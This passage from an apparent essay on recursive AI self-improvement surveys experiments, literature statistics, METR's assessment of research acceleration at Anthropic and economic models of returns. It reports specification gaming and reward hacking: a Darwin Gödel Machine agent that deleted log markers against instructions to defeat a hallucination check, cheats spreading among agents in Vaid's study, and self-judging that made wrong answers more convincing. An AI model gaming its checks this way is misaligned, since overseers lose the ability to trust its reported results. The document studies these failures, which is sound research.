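| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

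This is good evidence that the search had produced a better improver. The result was consistent across the five runs and came in a field that the search had not used. But the starting grader scored zero because of its output format, so some of the gain must come from fixing the format. The comparison also gives each improver the same number of generations, but not the same amount of computing. An evolved improver can call the language model more often within a generation, which may explain part of its advantage.

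The advantage also shrank in a longer test. Zhang and colleagues let both versions keep editing their improvers on the mathematics task for 200 generations. The version that started with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience from the earlier fields seems to have provided a head start more than a higher final score. When the search began with ProofAutoGrader, a good human-designed grader, it raised the held-out score from 0.670 to 0.700. That gain probably indicates what such a loop can add to a working system better than the jump from zero does.

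#### What stayed fixed

In the main experiments, people also wrote the rule for picking parents. The rule gives each agent a weight that rises with the agent's score, then divides it by one plus the agent's number of working children. Suppose the three best agents score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and have three children, one child and none. Their weights are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.27, so the weakest of the three is the most likely to be picked. This keeps the search from building only on one successful agent and its descendants.

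In a separate experiment, the system started by picking parents at random and could rewrite the rule for choosing them. Averaged over the two jobs, it scored 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random picking throughout and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. In every run, the system soon produced versions of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that gives extra weight to options that have been tried few times. A well-known 2002 paper analysed this method, and the language model's training data very probably included it.

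Zhang and colleagues report that their system could not improve its language models or invent new tasks. Progress levelled off within a few hundred generations, which they suggest may be because the tasks and scoring were fixed. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### Training the model that proposes the changes

A better scaffold can improve the results of the same language model only up to a point. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes a system that changes the model's weights. The task is machine-learning engineering, in which the model is given a dataset and a goal and has to write a program that trains a good predictor. A search procedure repeatedly prompts the model to draft a program, improve or debug an existing one, or combine two. A computer runs and scores each resulting program.

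The team used programs and scores of this kind to train the model itself, making it more likely to produce changes that had scored well. They built 5,758 tasks, many of them from competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, and removed those that overlapped with the final benchmarks. The original model earned an average of 39.4% of the available medals on MLE-Bench Lite, and the trained model earned 60.6% with the same search procedure. Both had 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card. On NatureBench Lite, the original model matched the best published result on 50% of tasks, and the trained model did so on 70%.

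The language model is the improver in this system, and these comparisons show that training made it a much better one. But people designed and ran the training, and the improved model worked on other machine-learning programs, not on its own successor. *Frontis-MA1* presents this as a step towards recursive self-improvement rather than an example of it.

### The swap test

A run in which the gains get larger seems to show an improver getting better. Suppose a system's first improver raises a coding agent from 20% to 30%. The system then rewrites the improver, and the new one raises the agent from 30% to 45%. The gain has grown from 10 points to 15. But perhaps the agent had just acquired a tool for running tests, and any improver could have added 15 points from there. The run provides only two of the four results needed to tell:

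| | Starting from the 20% agent | Starting from the 30% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | 30% | unknown |
| New improver | unknown | 45% |

Chen and colleagues call the remedy a *swap test*. The experimenter makes two copies of the 30% agent, gives one to each improver with the same budget, and scores the results on new tasks. If both reach 45%, the new improver is no better than the old one. If the old improver's copy reaches only 38%, the new improver gained 7 points more from that starting point. The two copies must be identical, because two agents with the same score can differ greatly in how easy they are to improve.

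Tan and colleagues compared two versions of the improver in MetaRSI, a system that can change an agent's training data, scaffold and weights. The original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of the system, and the updated one added 7.2 to an identical copy. The update made the improver better at its task, but the test covered only one update. Showing acceleration would require a series of such tests in which the advantage kept growing, even after accounting for all the resources used to produce each new improver.

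Other swap tests have given weaker results. STOP, an earlier system that rewrites its own improvement program, produced a better improver when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A model may therefore need to be fairly capable before it can make useful changes to its own improver. In a test of AIDE², an improver discovered by the system finished at 0.780 and a human-designed one at 0.782, and the system's developers called the comparison inconclusive.

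### How often researchers run the tests

Chen and colleagues searched for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. They found 114 that reported experiments with an improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

| Evidence reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
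| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Two or more runs of the whole loop, with such an evaluation of each | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Swap test with equal budgets, among papers claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Held-out tasks matter because a loop can appear to work when every change is useless. If 99 proposed agents are no better than the original, the system will still accept about four of them because of random variation in the scores, and the apparent gain will average 2.5 times the standard error of a single score. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the apparent gain would average 16 points. This calculation assumes the agents' errors are independent. The agents attempt the same tasks, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it could still account for a good part of many reported gains.

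Repeated runs also matter because without them a research team can publish a lucky result without knowing it was lucky. Few papers include them, partly because they are expensive.

The figures in the table may be too high. An AI system did most of the first reading. In a random sample, it disagreed with a human reader 177 times, and a third reader agreed with the human in 174 of those cases. Among the papers in that sample that called their own systems recursive self-improvement, only 45% evaluated on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 14% repeated the whole loop. The count of swap tests is more reliable because it comes from an independent reading of every relevant paper.

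Most of the 26 papers that claimed a better improver reported some related comparison. Seven compared a system that could change its improver with one that could not, as the first *Hyperagents* experiment did. Such a comparison can show that editing the improver is worthwhile over a whole run, but the two systems soon have different agents to work on. Chen and colleagues excluded the transfer test in *Hyperagents* because it moved the task agent along with the improver. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November, after their search had closed, includes the experiment that moves the improver alone. This resolves that objection, except for the difference in computing.

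Researchers have run few swap tests, so the claim that the products of a search speed up the search is mostly untested. In the tests they have run, later improvers have often beaten earlier ones. This gives the claim some support over one or a few updates, but nobody has yet shown a long series of growing gains.

Nearly all of this work is also in fields where a computer can check the result. Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops in 22 fields, and 53 of them relied on exact answers, executable tests, simulations or the reproduction of a known result. They found none in economics, clinical decision-making, history or philosophy, although language models answer exam questions in those fields about as well as they do in several fields where loops already work. A superintelligence would have to excel in such fields too, but the outer loop still lacks a trustworthy fitness measure for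 them that is easy to apply.

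## Cases where search met the measure and missed the aim

A search can keep the better learners only if each one is scored, and scoring them by hand would take too long. Bostrom granted in 1997 that the scoring must be automatic, and also saw that an IQ test would not work. If the search used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern-completion puzzles, he expected it to evolve a network that answered those particular questions and failed on other problems.

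The size of the test supports him. The standard version has 60 questions with six or eight options each, so the complete answer key takes only about 170 bits. A program that could work out the patterns would almost certainly be longer. The score also rises with every correct answer, so selection can find the key one question at a time.

### What evolved instead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of this kind from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and scored well by falling over, and some somersaulted to get further. Sims then gave each creature time to fall before scoring began, and his later creatures evolved ways of moving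 about.

In a case closer to evolving a learner, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that no network could inherit the answer. But the highest-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating and refusing in turn. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

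Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the score and the goal is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. But they chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such mismatches happen.

Search can also meet the measure and miss the aim when a language model proposes the changes. Zhang and Hu's team set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own coding agents. When the input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the command. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed.

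To detect the fault, the team had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 by avoiding this and using its tools properly. In a run of 150 generations, one agent reached the perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions, so the check could no longer detect the fault. The runner-up, which scored 1.67, had actually reduced the fault. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, and reported that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

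### Why more selection can make things worse

Suppose that candidates' abilities average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a test measures almost all of them perfectly. But one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the test and scores 120, though its ability is only average. The search tries some number of candidates at random and keeps the top scorer:

| Candidates tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average ability |
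|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 108 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 120 | 50 |

Testing more candidates produces a better winner up to about a thousand candidates. Beyond that, the winner's score keeps rising while its ability falls, and with 100,000 candidates the winner is no better than one picked at random. Checking the test on a hundred random candidates would probably have revealed no fault. An evolutionary search can go wrong sooner, because the first candidate that exploits a flaw in the test passes the exploit on to its descendants.

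Ordinary random error does less harm. If ability and error both follow bell curves of the same width, half of the winner's lead is luck, however many candidates the search tries. A larger search picks a winner with more error, but also more ability. Retesting the winner shows how much of its lead was luck, but it does not expose the cheat in the table, which scores 120 every time.

New test questions don't help either if the grader has the same flaw. Chen and colleagues proved a simple version of this. If selection has raised the judge's bias in a system's favour by 20 points, and the final test's grader shares half of that bias, the test overstates the gain by 10 points. They also describe a robotics experiment in which each change had to pass repeat trials, fresh scenes and a held-out task. The program that checked whether the robot had reached its target counted anything within a certain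 distance as success, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. After 123 rounds, it had never succeeded at the intended task.

In 24 of the 114 papers that Chen and colleagues examined, some gains carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. Most of the papers did not report the scores needed to check for this, so 24 out of 114 is not a failure rate.

### Cheats that spread by example

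When agents can read each other's work, as in Group-Evolving Agents, a cheat can spread without selection. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test but allowed them to report the fault.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour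 cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem that Vaid gave to the networks. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. But an outer loop whose agents do copy each other would find a flaw in its score much faster than you would expect from the table, because once one agent found it, many others could copy it.

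### Letting a language model judge

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. In 34 of the 90 papers that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, the improvement loop relied at least partly on such a judge or on the system's evaluation of its own work.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on its own verdicts. Zhou checked the answers against a separate key that was not used in the training. The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The training had made the wrong answers more convincing to the model. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by three points and the model's scores for its own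 answers did not become inflated.

Adding judges hardly helped. A panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 55% afterwards.

To keep accuracy low, Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the gap must be small when a model is nearly always right. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points. But a search for superintelligence has to reward progress on problems that its current candidates mostly get wrong, and those are the problems where the gap can be largest.

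One remedy that worked well was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to work the problem out again. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself. On a problem beyond its ability, it would commit to a wrong answer and then reject the right one, so the method can't be used to identify a candidate much more capable than the judge.

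### A universal measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that no candidate could satisfy by memorising a particular test. It scores an agent π in every environment μ that a computer program could generate:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score by definition.

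Nobody can calculate this score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K in every case. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings and print the first one that has no description shorter than a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

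A programmer could approximate the measure by testing agents on a random sample of short programs, with a time limit and a new sample each round. That would prevent memorisation, but it might not select for the abilities people care about. Adding 100 bits to the length of an environment's shortest program reduces its weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, so success in any one complicated world, including ours, barely affects the score. The weights also depend on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter's result about unlucky choices of language applies to the measure as well as to AIXI. Gaspard's random games are a rough practical version of this idea, but the learning rule they produced was weak.

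### Self-play and generated environments

In self-play, a learner's opponent improves along with it, so the opponent never becomes too easy to beat. This worked for AlphaZero because the rules of Go determine who has won. Zhou's model also trained on its own output, but it evaluated that output itself, without rules like those of Go.

Even a clear win does not show that a program has the intended skill. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

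Clune's proposal to generate environments automatically would make it harder to succeed by memorising one world. But the networks that learned to alternate between eating and refusing did so even though the poisons changed every generation, because the way the experiment presented the objects had the same flaw each time. Choosing which generated environments to keep also requires another score. In 14 of the 90 papers, the system could change its own grader, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those 14 papers reported no fixed outside standard for the changes.

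An experimenter could also drop the score and let programs compete for memory and computing time, as in Tierra. Programs would then have no measure to exploit, because reproduction would be the only criterion. But selection would favour intelligence only if it helped programs reproduce.

### How far exact checking can go

Mathematical proof avoids many of these problems. Lean, a proof assistant, checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it, so a persuasive but mistaken proof fails the check however many attempts the search makes.

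In November 2026, Lean certified an AI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns functions of many two-valued inputs. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, considers functions whose values lie between −1 and 1 and which are polynomials of degree at most d, so that each term multiplies at most d inputs together. The theorem is that at least one input has an influence of at least

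c × V^(5/2) / d⁶

where V is the function's variance and c is a fixed positive number. An input's influence measures how much the function changes, on average, when that input flips. The earlier bounds for such functions shrank exponentially as d grew.

The result matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential part of the input, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the answer is nearly settled. For yes-or-no questions on most inputs, it therefore needs at most polynomially more reads than the quantum computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that this rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts already doubted, but does not weaken the case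 for quantum computers.

David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence chose the problem and built the system that solved it. Copies of a non-public Anthropic model looked up existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised each other's work. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day. For the conjecture's original form, this proof guaranteed an influence of at least (ε/d)²², where ε is the variance. The system later reduced the exponent to 11 and then to 7, and Lean checked both improvements. More searching brought real gains here because an improvement counted only if its proof passed the check. Without such a check, even experts can be misled for a time, as when two mathematicians announced a proof in 2019 and later withdrew it.

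Unlike Zhou's judge, a proof checker can also be far less capable than the system it checks. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that some had Lean certificates but that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was easier to follow. Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through it with help from Anthropic's public models and within days published a simplified version, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026).

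But an exact check can still accept a useless result if it checks the wrong statement. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution. Its users wanted it to fix a faulty sorting program, and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. A badly chosen definition in Lean could similarly let through a proof that doesn't establish the intended result, so people still have to read the formal statement, though that is usually much easier than reading the proof.

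Checking proofs in Lean also doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had identified this one as worth proving when they posed the conjecture and showed what would follow from it.

### Abilities without an exact check

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skill and general wisdom, which are both hard to score. If people rate their conversations with a candidate, flattery or deception may earn the highest marks. Wise advice is hard to grade because people disagree about what a good outcome would be, and the outcome may take years to appear. If it took ten years to test the economic policies proposed by each generation of candidates, a hundred generations would take a thousand years. Testing the policies in a simulated economy would be much faster, but the search could favor policies that exploit errors in the simulation, as Sims's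 creatures exploited his measure of speed.

The search might not need to score every ability directly. People can learn algebra even though natural selection never selected for it directly. Selecting for proofs, programs and games could likewise produce learners that also give good advice. But the experimenter would still have to check whether the advice was good, and a language-model judge might get that wrong in the same way Zhou's did.

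## What has been observed inside AI laboratories

AI companies run the largest search over learning systems. Each generation of language models now helps researchers build the next, so if the products of a search can speed up the search, these companies should be improving their models faster than they used to.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for such a speedup at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took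 no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one was about 15.

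The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, he writes, you could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. A single jump would be much weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research, because one unusually good or large model could cause it. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no other change, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope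 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

METR's staff do not seem to have found what they hoped or expected to find. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate is now 1.9 times what it was, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its earlier level. If the rate is actually 1.4 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

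METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. To explain it, training compute would have had to grow faster after October 2025 than before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but spending also grew very quickly in the earlier period.

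A new training method is harder to rule out. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast then, when coding agents were still too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling across the industry, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

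Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR also accepts that factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

A new training method should make the line steeper once, after which it stays straight, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors. nostalgebraist thinks the line has been roughly straight since the change, but there are few data points, covering only about a year.

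Outsiders cannot properly check METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year is especially hard to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain.

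A factor of two also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

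Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and her simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether 1.97 counts as two matters for the policy, but it makes almost no difference to what we know about the speed of research, because METR's own estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9.

### What the companies count

Companies also publish their own figures. The coding figures below come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* and Tom's Hardware's account of it. The two research figures come from ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

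| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers produce 8 times as much code | Lines of code added to the company's software, whatever they are worth |
| Claude writes more than 80% of that code | Who wrote the lines, not who decided what to build |
| Claude succeeds at 76% of the hardest coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier | Anthropic's least clearly specified coding tasks |
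| A Claude model makes training code run 52 times faster, up from 3 times a year earlier | One internal exercise that Anthropic repeats with each new model |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development | Work where Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision |
| OpenAI has an automated "research intern" | Well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

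None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole would take 74% as long, a speedup of only 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising it takes time. The 52-fold speedup does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, since its engineers may already have optimised the code they use.

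Anthropic itself warned that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies for research. He used a standard economic formula in which output depends on both code and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting the results. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then producing M times as much code raises their output by a factor of M^β. With β at one half, which Kwa thought reasonable, the result is:

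8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree, but the estimated rise in output is similar if code is a much worse or much better substitute. If more code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made them about 23 times faster at it to explain eight times as much code. They would put the time saved into other work, and their output would rise by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute for other work, researchers would code almost all day, AI need only have made them 4.2 times faster at it, and their output would rise by a factor of 3.1.

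Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In a small METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has increased about 4.4-fold, and the estimated increase in research output falls to about twofold. People also use AI to write programs they would not have written by hand, many of them barely useful. Kwa settled on an increase of about 2.5-fold and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

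Progress would still be less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power, and more productive researchers do not automatically get more chips. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which the speedup from extra labour is the factor by which labour increases, raised to the power 0.55. A 2.5-fold increase in labour would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This happens to match the part of METR's estimate that AI would explain, though both calculations depend on rough guesses and on Anthropic's data.

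Staff surveys have produced higher numbers. In March 2026 the median answer at Anthropic was that AI had increased people's output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says one reading of that claim is that AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. It considers this very unlikely. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Trials with individual programmers have shown that people are poor judges of their own speed with AI.

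### Benchmarks and real research

METR's factor of two applies to tasks with clear goals and clear answers, and much research is not like that. Some data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the difference is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task each company's models can handle in its own research with the length predicted from benchmark scores. Length is measured as the time a person would need, and the models had to succeed 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which comes from the company's description of Gemini 4 Argon. If benchmarks suggest that a model can do a 40-hour week of work, OpenAI's data suggest it can do a little over an hour.

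Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. His ratios are somewhat uncertain because they depend on converting general benchmark scores to task lengths, but only an enormous error in that conversion would remove a gap this large.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for its employees. So a top score on an index like the one behind METR's estimate does not guarantee that a model can do real work as well as an employee.

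Software shows a similar gap. In one of its *Notes*, from March 2026, METR found that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' changes that had passed the automatic tests.

If AI were making research much faster everywhere, discoveries should be arriving more often. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) examined public records up to August. Discoveries of software security flaws had sped up sharply. Mathematical results had sped up somewhat, although they are harder to count. There was no dramatic change in the discovery of optimisations, meaning faster or more efficient algorithms. Optimisations matter most for self-improvement because they are one of the main ways to make training cheaper. But companies have good reasons to keep them secret, and METR thought it quite plausible that they were doing so. The figures for mathematics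 are already out of date, because OpenAI released its 372 results in October.

You would expect this pattern, given that some work is harder to score than other work. An attacker can test a security flaw by exploiting it, and a computer can check a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a research question is worth a month of a company's computing.

### What people still do

At these companies, people still set the priorities and decide which results to believe. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The division of labor between people and AI has probably shifted since then, because by September Claude was leading a quarter of the research work, though still under human supervision. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, as opposed to an automated intern, by March 2028.

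Companies disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any contribution by AI to better models, while others reserve it for AI that works on its successors by itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the weaker kind has been going on for years, since people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said earlier attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

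All this supports the broad reading of the search proposal much more than the strict one, because Claude, GPT and Gemini were first trained on human text. Companies that want to do without human data, such as Ineffable Intelligence, have shown much less so far.

The same speedup also counts in favour of amplifying human minds. A researcher who gets twice as much done with Claude has a better tool, which is one of the forms of IA that Bostrom listed in 1998. As Claude leads more of the work and people only check it, the gain will look less like amplification and more like search by machines.

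METR's assessment is evidence that better models speed up research on the next ones. It covers a far larger and more realistic loop than the experiments with self-rewriting agents, but it is less controlled. METR compared two periods at one company, and the training methods, staff and amount of computing changed between them along with the models. A swap test would give matched research teams an older and a newer Claude, with the same chips and the same starting model, and compare what they produced. Anthropic could run a small version, for example by having each team spend a month improving the training of a small language model.

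## Economic models of whether improvement speeds itself up

METR's factor of two describes a single year. Whether each improvement will keep making the next one arrive sooner depends largely on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much an AI system can do on given hardware. Suppose researchers have spent a million hours improving it. A second million hours will double it if *r* is 1 and quadruple it if *r* is 2.

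Ideas usually get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research in a month. With fixed hardware, the two effects combine into one formula:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

If the first doubling takes six months, the rest go like this:

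| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 87 months |
| All of the first ten | 38 months | 60 months | 27 years |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into about 55 months. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so AI keeps improving itself but more and more slowly.

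No real process could follow the first curve to its end. The 47th doubling would take less than a day, too little time to train and test a large model. Efficiency also has a limit, since after 89 doublings, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would have to take less than one operation. The value of r must fall below 1 long before that, and the practical question is how many doublings happen first.

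Even at r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, and it arrives sooner only because the AI researchers have become twice as productive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that technological progress in general can accelerate in calendar time even as further improvements require more work.

### Many small insights or a few large ones

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, similarly asked what return a machine would get from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average. One of his main pieces of evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several-fold in a few million years, and he saw no sign that each step took natural selection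 much longer than the one before. This suggests that the returns to better brain design had not run out by the time humans appeared, but it is weak evidence of how hard the next improvement to an AI would be.

The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2008. In Hanson's view, progress consists mostly of many small insights, each useful in a limited area, so a machine would need thousands of separate improvements to leap ahead, not one deep principle of intelligence. The rest of the economy would be looking for those improvements too.

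Hanson's point counts against a sudden jump by one machine, but it does not determine the value of r. Ten thousand improvements of 0.01% each would together multiply efficiency by 2.7, and a company with many AI researchers could look for all of them at once.

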